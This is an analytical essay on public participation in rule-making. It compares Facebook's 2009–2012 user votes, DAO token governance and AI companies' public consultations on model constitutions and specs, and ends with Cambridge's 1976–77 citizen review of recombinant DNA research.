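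The low turnout made the 2012 result advisory, so Facebook could still have followed the majority, as it had in 2009 when the majority agreed with it. It had reason to doubt that 88% of its billion users wanted the old terms, because the voters had selected themselves and a campaign had recruited many of them. But it offered no evidence that most users wanted the new terms. A random sample of a thousand users would have been a better guide than 668,872 volunteers, and Meta, as the company is now called, later used random selection for its Community Forums.

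### When voters have money at stake

Low turnout might be peculiar to Facebook, where users had little at stake and the company could ignore the result. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) are a useful comparison. A DAO manages software that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. Its members hold tokens, which they can usually buy and sell, and most DAOs give one vote per token. Members vote on technical matters such as fees, interest rates and software upgrades, and on spending from a shared treasury that may hold hundreds of millions of dollars.

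Participation in DAO votes is higher than it was on Facebook but still low. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAOs, cites an average of about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations. The 6.3% average is about a hundred times Facebook's rate in December 2012 and about a fifth of its quorum. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied 48 large DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain. In the 36 that require holders to register tokens before voting, holders had registered an average of only 21% of eligible tokens. Exchanges held many of the rest for customers, who generally cannot vote with them.

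DAOs on another blockchain, the Internet Computer, have much higher participation. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found an average of about 64%. That figure is a share of voting power, not of people, and token holders there can set their tokens to copy another holder's vote automatically, so it is unclear how many people looked at the proposals.

Voting by token also concentrates power. In 39 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest holders had more than half of the votes. Holders can often delegate their votes to someone more attentive, but this tends to concentrate power further. On the Cardano blockchain, the ten largest representatives control 48.7% of the active voting power, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026). Cardano measures its thresholds against active tokens only, which avoids Facebook's impossible quorum but risks letting a small share of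 tokens decide a vote. If a fifth of tokens are active, a 67% majority needs only about 13% of the total.

Concentrated voting power seems to be bad for the organisations themselves. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study of 570 DAOs in *Management Science*, found that they grew more slowly when voting power was more concentrated. Its explanation is that large holders can push through proposals that benefit them at everyone else's expense. DAOs that gave more votes to people who locked up their tokens for longer grew faster, perhaps because those people could not sell quickly after a harmful vote.

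People who write proposals also have an advantage in votes held by decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes. An option that the proposal's author voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than a similar option the author did not choose. Being listed first gave an option a 7.7-point advantage. About a third of the author's advantage came from the author's own tokens. The rest may reflect deference, or authors may tend to propose what they already know will pass. Facebook also wrote its own ballots but lost two of three votes heavily, so writing the question does not guarantee a majority when organised opponents turn out.

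### Results that carry themselves out

Facebook's users had to rely on the company to carry out the result of a vote, but some DAOs have removed that dependence. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari et al., 2026) reports that half of the same 48 organisations vote on the blockchain, where a program can carry out a successful proposal without anybody's permission. The other half vote on a separate website, which costs voters nothing and attracts more of them, but a trusted group then has to carry out the result and can refuse.

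Automatic execution has its own risk, as the lending service Compound found in July 2024. A group bought and borrowed many tokens and proposed to move about $24 million of Compound's funds into a scheme it favoured. Its first two attempts failed, but fewer people voted against each new one. On the third, 82% of the votes in favour arrived in about the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes out of 1.3 million. The group dropped the proposal after negotiations. As a safeguard, Compound's members then voted to appoint someone who could veto proposals, though that person could also overrule an honest majority.

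## Public input to AI companies' rules for their models

Facebook asked a billion users to vote on its rules, and fewer than one in a thousand did. AI companies have mostly avoided this problem by asking a sample of people instead, usually about a thousand. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all run such exercises since 2022. These exercises cannot fail for lack of a quorum, so their influence depends on what the company asks and what it does with the answers.

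Most of the questions put to the public have been about the written rules for how a chatbot behaves. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls the rules for its models, including those behind ChatGPT, the Model Spec. A rule might cover whether the chatbot will write a campaign speech, or what it tells someone who thinks the moon landing was faked. Hundreds of millions of people may get the same default behaviour, so a small change in wording can matter a lot.

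### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to steer technology, to train a model on principles from ordinary Americans. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 adults took part, a sample matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

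Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements (agree, disagree or pass) and add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a constitution could not put into effect, which left 275 statements.

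They did not simply keep the most popular statements. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other:

score = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

If 95% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 81% of all participants support it, but its score, the product of the two shares, is only 0.52. The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the cut-off at 0.723. Neither share can be more than 1, so every statement included must have had at least 72% support in each group.

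Under the scoring used, a bare majority could not get a principle in, and the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. The chosen principles do govern the model even when the person using it disagrees with them, but that would be true of any single set of rules. A different drawback is that the scoring drops whatever divides people, and a company most needs guidance on those questions.

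### What the public's principles changed

Anthropic's training method requires principles written as instructions, so the researchers changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. The model learns from many such choices which kind of answer to give. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, and kept everything else the same.

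About half of the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, easy-to-understand answers and access for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what the model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what the model should avoid.

The public and standard models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4% correct) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, which include age, religion and disability. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so part of the difference may be due to chance. Human raters showed little preference between the two. The largest gap was 22 points on a chess-style rating, which means raters would pick one model over the other about 53% of the time. The paper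 labels the measure with this gap harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so it is unclear which model did better on it.

The public model's answers to political survey questions matched those of real Americans across the political spectrum less closely than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because the public model declined more often to give an opinion, and participants had asked for impartiality. On questions of fact, the public model was more forthcoming. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

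Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measures whether a model follows its constitution. They also left conflicts between principles to the model, so the public had no say in how to resolve them.

### How much of it reached Claude

The public model was a research project, but *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of its principles reached a product. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) also notes this addition.

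In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution, this time written internally. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" as authors, and thanks external reviewers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted fifteen reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it. It would be hard for a thousand people to write a long document that explains its reasoning on Polis, but they could have commented on a draft or voted on points where Anthropic's staff were unsure.

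In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users, in 159 countries, how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. That was about 80 times as many people as in the 2023 consultation, but these users were not proposing rules for its models.

### OpenAI: ten grants and a survey

OpenAI first paid outside teams to work out how to consult the public. In 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI", and nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners built prototypes, which OpenAI was free to use or ignore. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. OpenAI then did some smaller-scale work itself. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which influenced some of the rules.

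OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller exercise. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by giving the document to one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, and having it rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

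The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because it seems to be measured on pairs of answers, where random rankings would agree with the model's half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Where the Spec is vague, the model may have ranked answers by those learned preferences. The agreement would then be poor evidence that people would approve of the Spec itself.

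OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. A model searched the disagreements for patterns, proposed new wording, and checked whether it brought the two sets of rankings closer. A researcher also read the participants' reasons and drafted changes by hand. The manual approach was slower but caught things the model missed, such as the importance people would attach to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

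### What OpenAI adopted and what it turned down

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's main decisions, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account:

| Subject | What participants favoured | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience | Allowing it | Adopted, as a clarification | It fitted the existing principles |
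| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | More of it, among many participants | Refused | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowing it, among a large share | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards |

The adopted change was modest. The Model Spec already allowed "general" persuasive political content, and the new wording defines this as content for a broad or unspecified audience, even if it concerns a named politician or party.

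OpenAI's staff made all of these decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and people from many departments approve the final text. OpenAI did not check with the participants that its proposals matched what they had meant.

It also warned that changes to rules with higher authority were less likely to succeed. The highest rules in the Model Spec are hard limits that neither users nor developers can override. The public therefore had the best chance of influencing the lowest rules, which are defaults, such as the chatbot's tone, that users can already change just by asking.

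The Spec's general approach has changed little since. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared a new revision with an earlier version and found them similar in both philosophy and practice. OpenAI may not be listening, or most people may have been fairly content with the rules to begin with.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's participants talked to one another, unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's, who worked alone at a screen. Meta ran its first Community Forum in 2022 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. Their subjects included how open chatbots should be with users, how chatbots should handle cultural sensitivities and what data companies may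 keep.

The Stanford lab is known for deliberative polling, which works much like South Korea's reactor panel. Organisers survey a sample before and after its members study and discuss the subject. The final answers are meant to show what the public would think if it had done the same, so they are better evidence of considered opinion than a quick vote or ranking.

Ovadya and colleagues say that Meta's forums on AI informed the company's policies and product decisions. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Meta does not have to report which results it followed.

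Meta has since gathered opinions from a larger group in a simpler way. Its Community Alignment Dataset records the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries, recruited through the pollster YouGov, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Developers can train a model directly on such data, so it may affect a chatbot's behaviour more than a forum's report does. But the participants do not choose who uses their answers or for what purpose.

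### AI agents that deliberate for people

Few people would spend a weekend discussing every rule. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) tested having AI agents hold the discussion on people's behalf. The team, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, built agents that each interview one person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another model drafts a policy during the discussion and revises it in response to what the agents say.

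The researchers first ran 1,000 deliberations, using simulated people, on how to govern swarms of AI agents. The agents in these deliberations agreed at the earliest possible round every time, which is a bad sign if the people they represent disagree. The researchers then gave them the harder task of dividing a fixed budget among four AI safety priorities.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three procedures on this budget task. The scores are average satisfaction out of ten:

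| Procedure | How it worked | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person joined a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the person and spoke for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% comes from one questionnaire, and the effect sizes on the study's two other satisfaction measures correspond to about 58% and 40%. The fairness result is stronger, since fairness ratings for the agents and for direct discussion did not differ significantly.

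The term "direct discussion" overstates what took place, because participants talked to four AI agents. None of them deliberated with other people, as they could have in an assembly or a Community Forum. When the researchers asked participants to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, they split evenly.

A larger experiment with simulated people found a problem that would matter greatly in a real decision. Over 5,947 deliberations, it varied the instructions that people gave their agents and measured how closely the group's final budget matched each person's own. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 points. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a match of 80.

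People got a closer match if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to ask for exact figures. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 did best, and those based on Mistral Large did worst.

Even if everyone had one agent in a process like this, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or had access to a better model, could have much more influence than others. Among the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. If everyone used the same tactics, the advantages might cancel out, though the discussions would be longer and less pleasant. The researchers suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but have not tested this.

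Many people may not want an AI agent to represent them. In a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 26.6% would be comfortable with AI representing their arguments and 9.5% with AI attending a meeting in their place. Two-thirds of the sample were under 35, and all had reliable internet access, so the wider public may be more reluctant. However, participants in the DeepMind experiment, who had used an agent, generally agreed that it had represented them accurately.

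### How much power the companies handed over

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale called the Democracy Levels, inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It measures how much of a decision an organisation has transferred to a public process:

| Level | What the public process does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone | Anthropic's 2026 constitution |
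| L1 | Gives advice, which the organisation interprets as it likes | Anthropic's 2023 exercise, Meta's forums on AI, OpenAI's 2025 survey |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | None of these exercises |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | None of these exercises |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically when a set condition occurs | Facebook's user votes, on paper |
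| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | None of these exercises |

Ovadya and colleagues rate Meta's forums on AI at L1 and say that Anthropic's exercise was arguably a move from L0 to L1. The other placements follow from Ovadya and colleagues' definitions. DeepMind's experiment was not tied to a real decision, so it transferred no power.

Facebook's scheme shows that the formal level of public influence can be misleading. Enough comments automatically triggered a vote, but the quorum for a binding result was too high to reach, so the users' votes were only advisory in practice.

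A higher level is also not always better, since a binding decision by people who misunderstood the question could be worse than none. The framework separately rates the quality of a process, including how representative and well informed its participants are. Anthropic's exercise had little deliberation, so L3 would have been rash. L2 would have been much easier. It would have required Anthropic to announce beforehand how it would select and reword the statements, and on what grounds it might reject the result.

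### Should the companies keep the final say?

Critics see these exercises as consultations without authority. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier work on public participation lets people provide input but gives them no power over the resulting model. Daly (2026) points out in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that OpenAI itself has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI. A survey whose results the company can overrule falls well short of such a process. A low-effort consultation could also make a company's own rules look like the public's.

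OpenAI has some good reasons for keeping the final say. Participants in its survey judged answers one prompt at a time, so they could favour erotica without considering how to keep it from children, or tailored political messages without considering the effect of a campaign sending millions of them. OpenAI's staff also considered questions the survey could not cover, such as whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends. The company also bears the consequences of the rules, and one of the Model Spec's stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate".

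OpenAI was probably right to overrule the participants and refuse to allow more tailored political content, because the harm would fall mostly on people who received the messages and had no part in the survey.

But these are all arguments for a veto, and a company has a veto at L2. None of them is a reason why it cannot say in advance when it would use the veto, or give a reasoned answer to every proposal it rejects. OpenAI partly did this by explaining its main refusals and publishing the survey data.

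Ovadya and colleagues also respond to the objection that AI is too technical for the public. They argue that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex subjects with help from experts. They oppose leaving the matter to governments because, they argue, AI companies know more and can act faster. However, a company can also abolish a public process quickly, as Facebook did.

The weakness of the exercises and their lack of authority reinforce each other. No company should bind itself to rankings that people made without discussion, and few people will work hard on advice that a company can ignore. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 48.7% said a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. South Korea's reactor panel avoided both problems because it had time to study and a president's promise to respect the result.

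### Whether to build or release a model

In these exercises, no company asked participants whether it should build or release a model. Anthropic asked how a chatbot should behave, OpenAI asked which answers people preferred, and Meta asked about bullying and chatbots. DeepMind's participants came closest to deciding this, but they were dividing imaginary budgets.

Anthropic's process would have excluded the question even if participants had raised it, because the researchers removed statements they could not put into effect through a constitution. One of the public's statements, "AI should be controlled and have limits", reads more like a demand on AI companies than an instruction to a chatbot.

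Ovadya and colleagues think the safety standards a model must meet before release could be a suitable subject for a public decision. In their view, the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when it affects outsiders, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon meets all three conditions, while setting a chatbot's tone hardly meets them, since users can change it. By this test, the companies have often consulted the public on the decisions where the case for doing so was weakest.

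Asking the public about releases is difficult because much of the evidence about a model's dangers is confidential, and a company may have only weeks to decide. Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents representing members of the public could discuss information that a company cannot share publicly. But the people represented would then be unable to check what their agents had agreed to, or why. It would be simpler to ask a well-briefed sample of the public in advance how much risk is acceptable, and leave the company's own safety bodies to apply that limit to each model.

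## Residents reviewing gene research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked eight residents to consider whether Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could safely do the riskier experiments with recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, in a crowded city. Cambridge was asking members of the public whether something dangerous should go ahead, which the AI companies did not do in their consultations. For more than four months the residents questioned scientists who disagreed with one another, and the city council then turned the residents' advice into law.

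### Asilomar: scientists set their own limits

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. They cut the DNA with enzymes, link the pieces and put the result into a bacterium, which copies it whenever it divides. Supporters hoped for cheaper insulin, crops that could fix their own nitrogen and a better understanding of cancer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976).

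Much of the worry arose because the bacterium was usually a strain of *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object to putting such genes into a bacterium that grows in people's guts (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Critics feared that if the bacteria escaped, they might spread cancer or a new disease. Berg gave up the experiment.

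In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to some kinds of gene experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume the research with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these discussions on 23 June 1976. The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, which had airlocks and showers. A P3 laboratory had restricted access and lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flowed in when a door opened. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria, such as those at the level called EK2, that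 were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money, so private companies could ignore them. In *Dealing With Experts*, Park and Thacher (1977) also objected that most of the scientists who wrote the guidelines were using the technique or planning to. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, compared this to letting the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco safety.

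### Harvard's laboratory reaches city hall

Harvard wanted to convert some rooms into a P3 laboratory. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper, but the notice described the project as a renovation and did not mention recombinant DNA (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Hardly anyone came. Several Harvard biologists, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, opposed the plan, and in June the dispute made the cover of the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper.

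One of its readers was the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June, which turned out to be the day the NIH guidelines appeared. He told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning technical abbreviations, and asked whether they could guarantee zero risk, which no scientist could honestly do. He had also warned the press about Frankenstein, and told an interviewer the next year that he did it to get coverage.

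*Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber 2025) draws on a film of the hearing to describe an exchange between David Clem, a city councillor, and Mark Ptashne, the biologist behind the laboratory plan. Ptashne had said that the danger was purely hypothetical and also that he needed the experiments to learn how the genes of higher organisms are arranged. Clem asked how someone who knew so little about these genes could know enough to rule out a hazard. Ptashne's two claims don't strictly conflict, since one can know that a weakened bacterium dies outside the laboratory without knowing what every gene in it does. But Clem's question showed that a non-expert can test an expert's assurance by asking what it is based on.

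After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and decided to set up a review board. *Current Opinion* (1976), by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who opposed the research, complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. It also pointed out that experiments classed as less dangerous could continue with almost no physical barriers, although nobody had measured their danger.

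The board needed more time than the council had allowed, so the council extended the moratorium by another three months. In January 1977 the council refused Vellucci's request for 90 more days and added 30 instead. The moratorium lasted seven months in all.

### Who sat on the board

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members and explained his approach in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). He rejected some people's proposal for a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected others' proposal for a panel of biologists and geneticists. The council was considering the matter only because scientists disagreed about it, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable scientists who were still undecided.

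So the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board consisted of residents who did no such research. The voting members were four women and four men:

- a nun who was secretary to the board of a Catholic hospital
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- a former councillor who had chaired the health and hospitals committee
- a businessman and former mayor, Daniel Hayes
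- a structural engineer
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University and studied science policy.

The board's job was to advise the city's health commissioner. The acting commissioner was to chair it, but gave up his vote because advising himself could be a conflict of interest. Hayes took over as chairman.

Unlike the organisers of South Korea's later reactor panel, Sullivan did not pick members at random, and eight people were too few to represent a city of about 100,000. Some members were also not new to the subject. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People. That might have been a serious flaw if the board had split or recommended a ban, but it unanimously agreed to let the research go ahead.

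### How residents judged the experts

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Park and Thacher say that it met "biweekly", which here probably means twice a week. A hundred hours over about four months is five or six hours a week, which fits two evening meetings, and Cambridge Day (2026) gives the same frequency. The members therefore spent far longer on the question than almost any voter would, and they spent much of that time questioning people live who knew more than they did.

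The board heard from NIH officials, laboratory technicians, well-known advocates of the research and its most determined critics. It called itself a citizens' court and worked like a jury, hearing each side's case and cross-examining the witnesses. It wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, that standard would have ruled out the research, since nobody could prove that an accident was impossible. In practice, the members seem to have asked which safeguards would reduce the remaining doubt to a level they could accept.

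Krimsky described the members' reasoning in comments that Park and Thacher printed. The members noticed that many assurances of safety did not rest on hard data. Scientists argued by analogy, deduced from evolutionary theory that an engineered bacterium would be too weak to compete, or generalised from a few tests. Some members doubted that a test under ideal conditions showed what would happen in a busy laboratory. They also saw that the federal rules dealt mainly with immediate infection, although an escaped organism might cause a disease that took years to appear.

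The members could do all this without deciding which biologists were right about bacteria. An outsider can much more easily tell whether a claim comes from a measurement or an argument than whether it is true. People judge what builders and doctors tell them in the same way. The method has limits, because a deduction from good theory can be more reliable than a small experiment. Here, the deduction that engineered bacteria would compete poorly turned out to be largely correct, but the members could not have known that in 1976, and the scientists could not yet prove it. Krimsky was describing the work of his own board, so his account is probably flattering.

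### More than the federal rules required

The board presented its report in January 1977. It would allow P3 research under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards, which the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) then wrote into law:

- Every institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its internal biohazards committee had to include a technician and at least one outsider, whom the city's health board approved.
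- P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 level.
- Researchers had to check the purity of their strains and test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to detect engineered bacteria in their workers, including in their intestines, and report any unusual illness.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review all proposals and visit laboratories.

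The city banned more dangerous experiments. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The board also made recommendations that only the federal government could carry out, such as extending the guidelines to industry and keeping a national register of laboratory workers so that researchers could look for slow-developing diseases among them.

The EK2 rule caused the most argument. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the combination would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that the NIH might later move some experiments from P4 down to P3, and that the rule added "one more caution on the experiment, at not much trouble to the researcher", as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. But David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university's provost that the city had forbidden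 work he wanted to do, even though the NIH allowed it.

On 7 February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then passed the ordinance 9–0. Vellucci voted for it but filed an affidavit recording his opposition (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

### Did the residents change anything?

Scientists on both sides praised the board. Wald, who still opposed the research, said the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself" and had shown sober judgment. Meselson liked the spirit of the report. Wald's praise is better evidence that the procedure was fair, because his side had lost.

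One of the two main criticisms was that the board's question was too narrow. Sullivan had asked only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, which left out who would profit from genetic engineering, what people might use it for and whether anyone should alter living things in this way. Park and Thacher thought these were the central questions. The board acknowledged that the "profound philosophical issues" lay beyond its charge. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, later pointed out that almost nobody had discussed deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism.

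The board probably found it easier to agree, however, because its question was narrow. Its eight members had different religious and political views and might have argued for years about the ethics of altering life, but they were able to settle whether a laboratory needed to use weaker bacteria.

The other criticism is that the outcome was hardly in doubt. Leber revives a 1979 argument by Rae Goodell, a communications scholar who had interviewed many of those involved. In Goodell's view, the hearings mostly brought a dispute among Harvard's scientists before the public. Harvard was already close to approving the laboratory, the universities ran a publicity campaign and recruited Nobel laureates to write to the mayor, and the critics had no organisation behind them. Cambridge had also used citizens' committees before, so the method was less novel than its admirers said.

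This is persuasive about whether the research would go ahead, although a 5–4 vote for the moratorium suggests that a ban was at least possible. It is less persuasive about the conditions. Because of the board, Harvard and MIT had to accept stricter biological containment, outside members on their committees and a city body with the power to inspect, when they would otherwise have followed only the NIH guidelines. Harvard's laboratory was a poor test of these rules, because the NIH had relaxed its guidelines by the time it was finished and Ptashne could do the experiments in an ordinary laboratory.

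### The rules almost disappear

After the review board finished its work, the city nearly lost the rules the board had recommended. The new Biohazards Committee had no members from the review board, and in December 1977 its chairman had to ask three former board members for "guidance and help as to what our role should be" (Dahl (1977), in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the whole ordinance while passing another one. By the spring of 1979 the committee had lost so many members that it could not legally act.

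The mistake came to light in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. Biogen helped the city revive the rules and extend them to commercial production, though it could have taken advantage of the gap. The council passed the new version in 1981 by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci against.

Scheffler uses Biogen's internal documents to explain why it chose Cambridge. The company's American advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its finance director noted that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while the surrounding towns were still unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules for gene research. About 200 residents came to question its plans, the city refused a permit, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge. Biogen did not ask for lenient rules, but it objected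 to renewing its permission publicly every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building, and it got an annual inspection instead. In later years, before lending or leasing to a company, banks and landlords asked the city for proof that the company had been through the city's review.

Cambridge now has 130 biotechnology companies with permits, according to Cambridge Day, and about 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules by 2024. The regulations did not drive the industry away. It is harder to say whether they attracted it, because the two universities would have drawn companies anyway and the industry also grew quickly in California under looser rules. Vellucci came to accept the industry, and when Biogen opened a production plant in 1983, he joked that the company's treasurer was on the way to the city offices with the tax payments.

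The code still bans experiments at the highest containment level, but it has become more permissive in other ways. In 1977, if the NIH moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the city's committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a change to the federal guidelines takes effect locally unless the health commissioner acts within sixty days.

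### How the feared hazards turned out

Recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis in the fifty years since, in Cambridge or anywhere else. In one accident, in June 1982, a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from the sewers. By then most specialists believed that the laboratory strain could not settle in a healthy person's gut, and that ordinary bacteria usually outcompete those with added genes.

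The extra safeguards probably prevented little, because places without them had no disasters either. They were still not a mistake, because the board had to decide on thin evidence and chose conditions that the city could relax later. It avoided the serious mistake of a permanent ban, which Vellucci favored on the same information.

### Would the same method work for frontier AI?

One of Cambridge's advantages was that the laboratories stood inside the city, and Massachusetts law let the city prohibit anything it judged dangerous to public health. The state's highest court confirmed that power in the 1980s, when a consulting firm challenged a local ban on testing toxic chemicals.

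Even so, some of the work moved. Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT and in New York, and Walter Gilbert, one of Biogen's founders, did important experiments at Porton Down, a British centre for biological warfare research, to avoid delays in Cambridge. The danger could also have spread beyond the city. The chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee said that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". Both problems are worse with frontier AI, as the town votes on data centres showed. Only a national review body could do much about them, and it would need agreements with other countries.

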